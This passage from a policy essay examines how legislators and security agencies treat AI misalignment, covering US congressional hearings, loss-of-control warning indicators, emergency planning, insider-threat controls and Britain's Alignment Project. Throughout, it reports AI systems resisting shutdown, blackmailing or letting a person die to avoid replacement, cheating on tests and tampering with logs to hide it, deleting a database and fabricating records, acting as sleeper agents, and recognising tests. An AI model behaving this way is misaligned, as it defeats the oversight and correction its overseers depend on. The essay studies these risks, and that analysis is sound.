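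Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI model could act one way for six months and then another way. Clark said it could. Anthropic's researchers had shown that someone can build a "sleeper agent", a model that seems fine until it receives a trigger word and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Checking one model for this would take one of Anthropic's teams about a month, so Clark considered the spread of Chinese models a potential security threat. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better, and asked another witness what the United States should watch out for in Chinese AI.

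Each of these steps is reasonable, but by the end the two men were discussing a different danger. Dunn had asked about an American model that tried blackmail although nobody had told it to. Clark described a sleeper agent, which is a form of sabotage because a person plants it on purpose. Clark made a good point about publication, since outsiders can study a fault only if they know about it. But publishing a fault doesn't repair it, and a congressman's computer is probably more likely to run an American model than a Chinese one.

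Clark had reasons to steer the conversation this way. He was speaking to a committee on China, he wanted stricter export controls on chips, and his company competes with Chinese developers. He still included misalignment in his proposals, asking the government to build up its capacity to test models for national security risks and for "further afield ones, like the blackmail example". That wording puts misalignment outside national security, even though he was asking a national security committee to pay for work on it.

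Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army that has escaped their control, and moments later warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. But he also said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until people know it is safe, and promised a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. Later he pressed Clark about another Anthropic test, in which a model let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced, and Clark confirmed the result.

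Beall had helped write the Gladstone report and was by then president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two separate races. One was against China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built.

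These are close to the two accounts that Sears thought compete for leaders' attention, and Beall wanted the committee to accept both. He recommended tighter chip controls, less regulation and faster military adoption in response to the rivalry. To address the danger to humanity, he proposed a classified government programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He would also consider a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

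Representative Dusty Johnson seems to have focused mainly on the rivalry with China, and to have treated fear of advanced AI as a reason to build it faster. He said the testimony had probably frightened many of the members, and concluded, "We have got to win." He then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped the car market grow. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, thought safety could slow the country down, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

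In 2025, Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what red line the United States could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall put it at the point where an AI system can build its own successors, a line that applied to any country. Moran agreed, and said again that America had to win. His questions gave little sign of the bill he would introduce thirteen months later with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems to shut down, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

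### A danger from any developer

Only Beall and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, used the phrase "loss of control" at the China committee's hearing. Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for the whole world. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that every country would have to deal with. This second question best separated the danger of losing control from the rivalry between countries, but her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

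In April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, similarly asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction as it raced ahead, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). He was speaking at a House Oversight roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Beall, who also attended, this time warned that America could lose its competitive edge unless Congress acted on key national security concerns.

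At the same meeting, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might stop American troops from using lethal force because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral. A commander would consider this misalignment, though someone who feared unlawful orders might call it a safeguard.

By the hearing on 30 September 2026, members had a real case of an AI system acting on its own. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs lists the hearing as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Rogue AI*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, chaired it. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

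Senators from both parties still raised China. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught between the dangers of continuing and falling behind.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, didn't accept this. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he pointed out that China severely restricts the internet and social media, and he doubted that its government would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly. If he is right, Beijing has its own reasons to restrain AI, and an American safety rule would not automatically give China the lead.

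Gallego argued from how the Chinese government treats other technologies, but that evidence is only suggestive. A government could censor chatbots strictly and still take great risks with military AI, or lose control of a system by accident. His argument does rebut the stronger claim that China would certainly ignore the danger.

He then asked Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test models for deception, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was only partly in English and that people could not fully understand.

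Gallego asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution yet. They could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he thought this would be "very brittle". His doubt makes sense, because people who can't read the original reasoning can't check a translation of it.

This exchange started with China and ended with a fault in an American model, the reverse of the exchange between Dunn and Clark. No adversary had caused the fault, and a Chinese laboratory with an unreadable model would have the same problem. Hobbhahn was also less reassuring than Clark, who had told Dunn not to worry because the companies were doing the research. Hobbhahn told Gallego that researchers had no dependable answer. Clark works for a developer and Hobbhahn for an outside evaluator, which may explain part of the difference. The break-in may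 explain more, but the two hearings differed in too many ways to be sure.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, gave senators another reason to look beyond China. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) described a race between two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, to automate AI research. He guessed there was about an even chance that someone would succeed by the end of 2028.

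Kokotajlo expected misalignment to become harder to notice before then. Models increasingly recognize tests, their written reasoning is getting less informative, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to tamper with the records of what they did. He said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently been given some alignment training, and had received reasonable-looking scores when their developer tested them for misalignment. His dates are guesses, but here he was describing a past event, and it is a strong reason not to rely on such scores.

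The hearing also covered misuse. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial computers, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had pointed the attacker towards the network that ran the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The attacker was using AI as a tool, and Gaudette proposed the usual remedies for hacking, including better sharing of information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

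### What the proposals would do

Although the September hearing was about national security, Hawley wanted to treat AI agents as products. He said that if a company recklessly builds an agent that shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the company should be responsible. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes.

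Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that some cases could fall outside criminal law because of the need to prove intent. He recommended strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

Ohm's standard covers hidden misalignment better than Hawley's. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly and releases it, but the agent passed only because it recognized the tests, and it later damages a power station. A court might well find that the developer wasn't reckless. Under strict liability the developer would pay anyway, and so would have a reason to look for faults that ordinary tests miss. Neither rule would help much after a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

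Hawley's plan relies on liability, an ordinary legal tool, so it hardly fits the theory that calling something a security threat leads to exceptional measures. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the hearing to promote a bill that is closer to security policy. The bill, which he and Hawley had sponsored, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents. According to Roll Call, those incidents could include loss of control, the weaponization of a system by foreign adversaries, and harm to civil liberties, competition or jobs. The bill would therefore treat misalignment separately from misuse, and its tests would be worthwhile even if the United States had no foreign adversaries.

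Hobbhahn asked for independent evaluators inside the companies while they develop and use their models, and for developers to preserve people's ability to inspect the models' reasoning. Kokotajlo wanted more openness, and complained that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had been on site for only six days. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to use less of their computing for AI research and development. He cited estimates that both used around half, and he suggested 10 per cent as an example, which would be a far larger cut than anything Hawley was asking for.

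Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, though several members backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. No AI developer took part. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he declined. OpenAI said it received the invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing.

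Compulsory testing had already come up in 2025, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether an outside party should have to verify some high-risk AI systems. Clark thought it was too early, because experts first had to agree on the tests. The voluntary agreements of the time covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and some kinds of cyberattack, so they mostly addressed misuse. A model could pass all the tests for these risks and still be inclined to blackmail its owner.

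Some measures that lawmakers justify as defenses against adversaries would also help contain an AI agent that nobody had attacked. One example is a bill House Republicans introduced in November 2026 to help federal agencies identify the AI agents running on their networks, limit what each can access, monitor them and shut them off. The bill's sponsor called every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

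### Whether the word "security" persuades people

At the 2023 hearing, Alstott made a practical argument for treating AI risk as a security issue. He said Americans have diverse values but largely agree on national security and public safety, so a new government body for AI could start with a mission in those areas. His argument is plausible, and it helps explain why witnesses who worry about misalignment keep bringing it to security committees.

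The choice of words can, however, draw attention away from loss of control. When Representative Ashley Hinson spoke of China trying to "weaponize" American technology, Beall thanked her for using that word instead of "misuse", because it made the stakes clear. "Weaponize" is the stronger word, but it implies intent, so the more a witness relies on it, the less the testimony addresses systems that go wrong by themselves.

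The hearings can't show how much difference the wording makes, because the committee, the witnesses and the news also changed between June 2025 and September 2026. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could describe the same testing programme to two randomly chosen groups of officials, as protection against unreliable AI for one and as protection of national security for the other, and compare how many in each group would fund it. They should also ask each group what the programme is for, since officials might support it in the mistaken belief that it is meant to catch Chinese spies.

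More than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Because the poll grouped AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. The poll is good evidence that voters care about the subject, but it gives little indication of whether they fear loss of control or find a security argument convincing.

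The same election gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, so from January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs, who will have the main say over which witnesses appear. Before then, the House cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026 on frontier AI, risks to encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's notice, *Not If, But When*. Two of the four witnesses come from the cybersecurity companies Dragos and Armadin, a third from a coalition concerned with the security of industrial systems, and the fourth from the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West made their case against speculative claims about existential risk. None of them is from METR or Apollo Research, which suggests that members will hear more about defending networks from attack than about why a model might attack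 one unprompted.

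## Whether security agencies' methods work without an enemy

Security agencies mostly deal with people who mean harm. Some of their methods, most clearly punishment, depend on that intent. Others only require noticing a danger early or preparing for it, and these work fairly well on an AI system that has learned the wrong goal. But agencies using them still rely on AI companies for most of the information, and these methods do more to limit the damage than to correct what the system has learned.

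### Intent, capability and opportunity

Analysts usually assess a threat by asking whether an actor wants to do harm (intent), can do it (capability) and has an opening (opportunity). If any of the three is missing, the threat is small. Britain has more nuclear weapons than North Korea, but American officials don't worry about a British attack because Britain doesn't want to launch one.

Capability and opportunity are fairly easy to apply to AI, because developers can test what a model can do and people largely control its opportunities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at where people deploy a system, what tools it can reach and what permissions it has. A government is better off here than with a foreign enemy, because a company can decide whether its agent gets a password, whereas the government can't take away a foreign hacker's computer.

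Intent is the difficult part to assess when the threat is a misaligned model. Analysts infer a government's intentions from its interests, past conduct and private messages. But when a model learns a wrong goal in training, nobody chose that goal, so an analyst who looks for a hostile intention may find none and conclude that there is no threat.

The nearest substitute for intent is propensity, meaning how often a system does something in given circumstances. Propensity can change with small details, such as the wording of an instruction. A foreign government's intentions also change, but rarely because of such details. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models did this less often, though not all of them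 stopped.

When analysts can't read an opponent's intentions, they often plan against the opponent's capabilities instead. AI control takes the same approach to a system that may be untrustworthy. This is a sensible precaution, but a buyer can't use it to determine which of two equally capable models has learned the right goal.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies listed the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, such as moving troops or preparing missiles, and watched for them. This practice is called indications and warning. Each expected step is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. The US military defines an indicator as information about "the intention or capability of an adversary".

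Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Kelly had worked for the FBI and the National Security Council. The team removed the adversary from the definition of an indicator, which became any behaviour of an AI system that could signal progress towards a loss of control. They also left out international rivalry, explaining in the institute's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* that the concern "isn't about one country gaining advantage over another".

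They propose seven indicators but don't assign any agency to collect them. The places where the signs would appear suggest who would have to report them:

| Indicator | What the system does | A possible sign | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues a wrong goal while appearing aligned | Written reasoning that is missing or inconsistent | The developer |
| Manipulation | Exploits people who are easily influenced | Different treatment of vulnerable users | The developer, which can compare conversations |
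| Deception | Creates false beliefs | Answers that differ between tests and ordinary use | The developer and outside testers |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown or correction | A disabled shutdown mechanism | Whoever runs the system |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access or help beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections | Cloud companies, network operators and victims |
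| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal that only worked in training | Good results in training and bad ones elsewhere | Customers |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or safe | Changes to the model that nobody recorded | The developer |

An intelligence agency can watch foreign troops by satellite, but it can't see most of these signs unless a company shares its records. Sometimes the company hasn't noticed the signs either. CNAS (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently learned of the Hugging Face break-in only about a week later, when the victim described it publicly. A warning system should therefore collect reports from possible victims as well as developers.

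Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then combine the signs into warning levels, in the style of Britain's terrorism threat levels:

- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any signs.
- **Level 1:** signs appear only in research and controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same sign.
- **Level 3:** incidents form a pattern across different uses, or two indicators appear together.
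- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and the harm is large.

They don't say what anyone should do at each level, though they promise later papers on reducing the risk. Until a government attaches duties to the levels, nobody has to act when the level rises. A government could, for example, require companies to report incidents to CAISI at Level 2, send outside investigators and stop wider release at Level 3, and withdraw the model at Level 4.

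The levels are also hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. These three indicators, with concealment and measurable harm, meet most of the description of Level 4. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. They take no position on the current level, and two careful officials could easily disagree about it.

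A warning sign is useful only if it is more common before a disaster than at other times. Suppose one system in 100 is heading for a loss of control. If 90 per cent of those systems deceive people but 80 per cent of harmless ones do too, seeing deception raises the probability from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent. If just 5 per cent of harmless systems did it, the probability would rise to about 15 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' list of seven indicators is so broad that it will produce constant warnings. They report that all seven have already appeared in some form, and they even count insecure computer code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study of 7,700 AI-written files in which about 12 per cent had security flaws.

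Cold War analysts could study how earlier wars had begun, but no loss of control in the strict sense has occurred, so nobody can check which signs precede one.

Some kinds of loss of control might give no sign. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to shape their own future. All seven indicators describe what an AI system does, so they would miss people who gradually stop checking its work. An agency could look for that by measuring how often its staff reject a system's recommendations and testing whether they can still do the job without it.

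Safety engineers already collect reports of near misses, as airlines do. Indications and warning adds a common scale and a requirement to decide in advance what would be alarming. This helps when a company under commercial pressure might otherwise explain away each incident. But a warning prevents a loss of control only if someone with authority acts on it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by Level 4 the system may already be in large-scale use.

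### Emergency preparedness

Emergency planning depends less on having an enemy, since it also covers floods and epidemics. China groups AI security incidents with natural and other disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on both pandemic planning and counter-terrorism, and included loss of control among its scenarios.

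Planners need to agree on what counts as an emergency. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players without such thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

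Definitions of loss of control differ widely. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 includes a system that behaves contrary to human instruction, which seems to cover the deleted database. The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude it. An emergency office that used the bill's definition would have far too many cases, but if it waited for a case that met the report's definition, it might start too late. It would make sense to use the broad definition for reporting incidents and the narrow one for invoking emergency powers.

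American law and procedure often assume an enemy. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report, describe three instruments that fit misalignment poorly:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was the main law behind 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976. It applies only to threats that come at least substantially from abroad. A president could hardly use it for an American model that went wrong in an American data centre.
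- The incident response playbook of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers confirmed or suspected "malicious cyber activity". An agent's break-in would look malicious at first, but officials might drop the case once they learned that nobody had ordered it.
- CISA can issue emergency directives, and in 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a faulty remote-access product. These orders bind civilian federal agencies and companies that run systems for them, but not an AI developer whose agent has escaped.

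A response is still possible without an enemy. The National Emergencies Act does not require a threat to have a foreign source, and it gives a president access to more than 130 other legal powers, although Congress wrote them for other purposes. Egan and colleagues propose a federal definition of an AI incident that separates attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and cases in which failure or misuse of an AI system endangers essential services. Their third category would bring misalignment into the playbook, but separating failure from misuse would help investigators know whether to look for a culprit.

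AI risk has been called "a public problem in private hands" because companies have the technical knowledge and decide whether to share it. A lawyer reportedly advised one leading developer not to cooperate with the government on tests for dangerous weapons knowledge, since the results might lead to lawsuits or regulation. Companies can also be criticized for being open, as Anthropic was when it reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the police or journalists about a user's misconduct. Later tests found that several other companies' models did the same.

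Egan and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers, regular exercises with AI companies, and a plan for compulsory reporting if voluntary reporting fails. They also want an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand evidence, modelled on the Cyber Safety Review Board. That board investigated the Chinese state's 2023 break-in at Microsoft and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. A board that looks beyond the attacker in this way could also investigate an incident with no attacker. Its findings might prevent another incident, which an emergency plan alone can't do.

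*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what to do once a system is out of control. It separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the extreme, power supplies. For accidental cases, he prefers circuit-breakers, which automatically stop an activity before anyone understands the cause. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too far.

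The distinction requires officials to judge intent again. An agent that learned to treat every customer record as a reward might get around each barrier without aiming to escape human control, and it isn't obvious which plan would apply. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, but his framework doesn't cover detection or verification, so officials would still have to find out which kind of case they faced. Circuit-breakers seem the better first response because they work whether or not the agent is trying to escape. But they suit sudden failures better than slow dependence, because switching off a system that everyone relies on could do great harm.

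Gruetzemacher also recommends resilience, which means preparing society so that an incident, or the response to it, does less damage. Suppose shutting down a group of data centres costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the alarm were real. On expected cost alone, officials should act when they think the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 per cent. If backup systems reduced the cost of a shutdown to $2 billion, that threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent. Better preparation lets officials act on weaker evidence, which matters when the evidence is likely to be poor.

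Resilience works against both attacks and accidents. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for it on the grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Much of resilience work is ordinary safety engineering on a national scale, but security institutions add the authority to coordinate many agencies and companies in a crisis. Most resilience measures limit harm after control has failed. Some, such as power plant emergency switches that only people can operate, could also stop a recoverable incident from becoming permanent.

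### An AI agent as an insider

An insider threat is someone who uses legitimate access to an organization to cause harm. An AI agent with a company's passwords has similar access, and Anthropic has described models like those in its blackmail test as potential insider threats. The comparison is useful because insider-threat programmes limit what even trusted people can do.

| Measure | With an employee | With an AI agent |
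|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Staff see only what their job requires | Works well, and the operator can set limits for each task |
| Approval by a second person | A traitor needs an accomplice | Weak if the second check comes from the same model |
| Background check | Investigators look at past jobs, debts and foreign contacts | The nearest equivalent is the training record, which the developer holds |
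| Loyalty test | Hard to repeat without the employee noticing | Testers can run thousands of trials, though the model may recognize them |
| Dismissal | Removes the problem | Other copies of the model probably have the same fault |

The second row shows how much depends on people being different from one another. If one employee in 100 would approve a theft, the chance that two unrelated employees both would is one in 10,000. If two copies of a model share a fault that appears in one case in 100, they may both fail in that case, so the second check adds almost no protection. This supports the CNAS recommendation to buy models from at least two independent developers. Using two developers still gives less protection than the calculation suggests, because companies often train on similar data by similar methods.

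Spy-catchers also rely on evidence that a misaligned model doesn't produce, since it has no bank account to inspect and no foreign handler who might betray it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, after buying his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

In other ways a model is easier to investigate than a person. Engineers can copy it, put the copy in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it behaves differently. They can also use interpretability methods, which have no equivalent for employees. Most of this requires access to the model itself, so an agency that rents a model from a company can monitor its actions but often can't investigate why the model took them.

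Counterintelligence officers can add their long experience with deception to ordinary safety engineering. Their restrictions can prevent a misaligned AI agent from doing serious harm by denying it the opportunity, and that may be enough for an agent that does routine office work. But the restrictions don't correct the agent's aims, so they become less adequate as organizations give agents more access to do more valuable work.

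### Whether anyone can be deterred

Deterrence works on someone who understands a threat, believes it and has something to lose. It may not work on an AI system that has learned the wrong goal, because the threatened consequences may play no part in how the system chooses its actions.

Gruetzemacher suggests that resilience could still deter a sufficiently capable AI system, because it would be less sure that an attempt to take control would succeed. This is possible if the system makes long plans and weighs its chances. But some models already behave better when they recognize a test, and deterrence might similarly lead a misaligned system to wait, making it look safer without changing its goals.

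Companies and governments are easier to deter than an AI system, and they decide whether to build and release it. Rival states might threaten each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and a government can fine developers in its own country. Suppose a company saves $20 million by skipping safety tests and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine is more than $200 million. If inspectors and whistleblowers raised the chance to 50 per cent, a fine above $40 million would be enough.

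This reply works well for carelessness but less well for hidden misalignment, because a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe sees no violation to avoid. Strict liability, which Ohm recommended to the Senate, would hold that developer liable too. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms as uncertain.

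If every incident brings a heavy fine, companies will also report fewer of them, and agencies will lose information they can't easily get elsewhere. Egan and colleagues would give companies some protection from liability in return for cooperating with their proposed review board. Lawmakers could also set much heavier penalties for companies that conceal an incident than for those that report it promptly, while still making companies compensate victims.

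## What the British government funded under the name of security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and critics feared it would lose interest in misalignment. Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million. The institute promised a second round of grants for that summer, but in August it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

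### A new name and a shorter list of risks

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023. It was the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its founding aims covered both the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the chance that humanity would lose control of a superintelligence (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election.

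Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes a new team at the institute to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Bias and freedom of speech were outside its remit.

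The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the serious risks, all of which a person has to intend. It did not list loss of control. Yet Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

Some readers did not believe that. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would turn from the risks of AI to cybersecurity and crime. The Center for AI Policy objected that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, although AI systems had already strategically deceived people and resisted being shut down. It also conceded that the institute might have changed only its name.

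Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and its warning that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He said the country must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. Kyle (2025) repeated the passage the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, and told her that his department would handle bias through other programmes.

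The government left misalignment out of its widely seen announcement but included it in documents that few people read. Kyle also presented it as a future risk, after the present risks from crime and weapons. Misalignment still fell within the institute's remit, and the institute soon spent money on it.

### How the Alignment Project worked

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and introductions to private investors for work with commercial potential. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. They did not need a background in alignment, according to the government's grant notice, *The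 Alignment Project*. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one application in 13. The funded projects came from eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

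These sums are large for this field, though small for a government. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the British fund, which began with about $20 million, to the spending of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest charitable funder of such work. Open Philanthropy had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

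The government did not pay for all of it. The funders fall into four groups:

| Group | Members | Amounts in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | The institute itself, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None for any single body |
| Foreign public and research bodies | The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | None |
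| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS |
| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

OpenAI contributed about 21 per cent of the £27 million. If the total includes all of the AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together supplied about 39 per cent. Everyone apart from OpenAI contributed about £21.4 million, so the British taxpayer's share must be smaller than that, but the government has not announced a further breakdown. Britain organized the fund and provided the staff who ran it.

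OpenAI's funding is awkward because the institute also tests OpenAI's models. The danger seems limited, since the grants go to outside researchers rather than to the people who do the testing. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed independent teams trying different approaches. But researchers who hope for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass a company that helped pay for the first, so it would help to know exactly how much each funder gave.

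### What three of the projects study

The institute described three projects to show the range of its choices.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, which should help the model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to copy undesirable behaviour from human writing. Another part divides reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. The researchers train the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own aims) as possible, because a system without aims has less reason to deceive anyone.

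This design helps only if the written exchange stays readable and matches what the components are doing. Marius Hobbhahn's Senate testimony about reasoning that people can no longer interpret suggests that neither is guaranteed. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it dealt with that connection, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

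Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead an economics project. They work on mechanism design and information design, which study how rules, incentives and information affect what people do. For example, an auctioneer can choose rules under which bidders gain nothing by lying about what an item is worth to them. Bergemann and Morris want to find similar rules for AI systems in use. They will model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and the trade-offs involved.

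They will also study memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with an employee. An agent that forgot every earlier inspection, for example, might find it harder to predict the next one, but it might also forget a correction.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training relies on an optimizer, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings to improve its results. The agent in the video game ran past the coin because many different settings can produce equally good results in training, and engineers cannot easily predict which ones the optimizer will reach.

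Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Engineers could use this to estimate, before training began, how likely each kind of solution was, and perhaps change the odds. The project will test the method on larger models than before and examine whether it can steer training from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. The method may predict the mathematics of training well but tell researchers little about a model's aims, because nobody yet knows how to recognize a goal like "get the coin" among the model's billions of numbers.

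All three projects would be just as useful if Britain had no enemies. Scientist AI and the new optimizer are also attempts to change what a model learns, whereas most security methods that agencies have borrowed only limit what it can do afterwards. All three projects are early research, however, and none gives the government a tool it could use on a current model.

### Collective security for researchers, trust for the public

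The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* listed two problems for applicants to work on. One was how to stop an AI system from endangering "our collective security" even if it tries to. The other was how to build systems that would not try. The first is close to AI control and the second to alignment.

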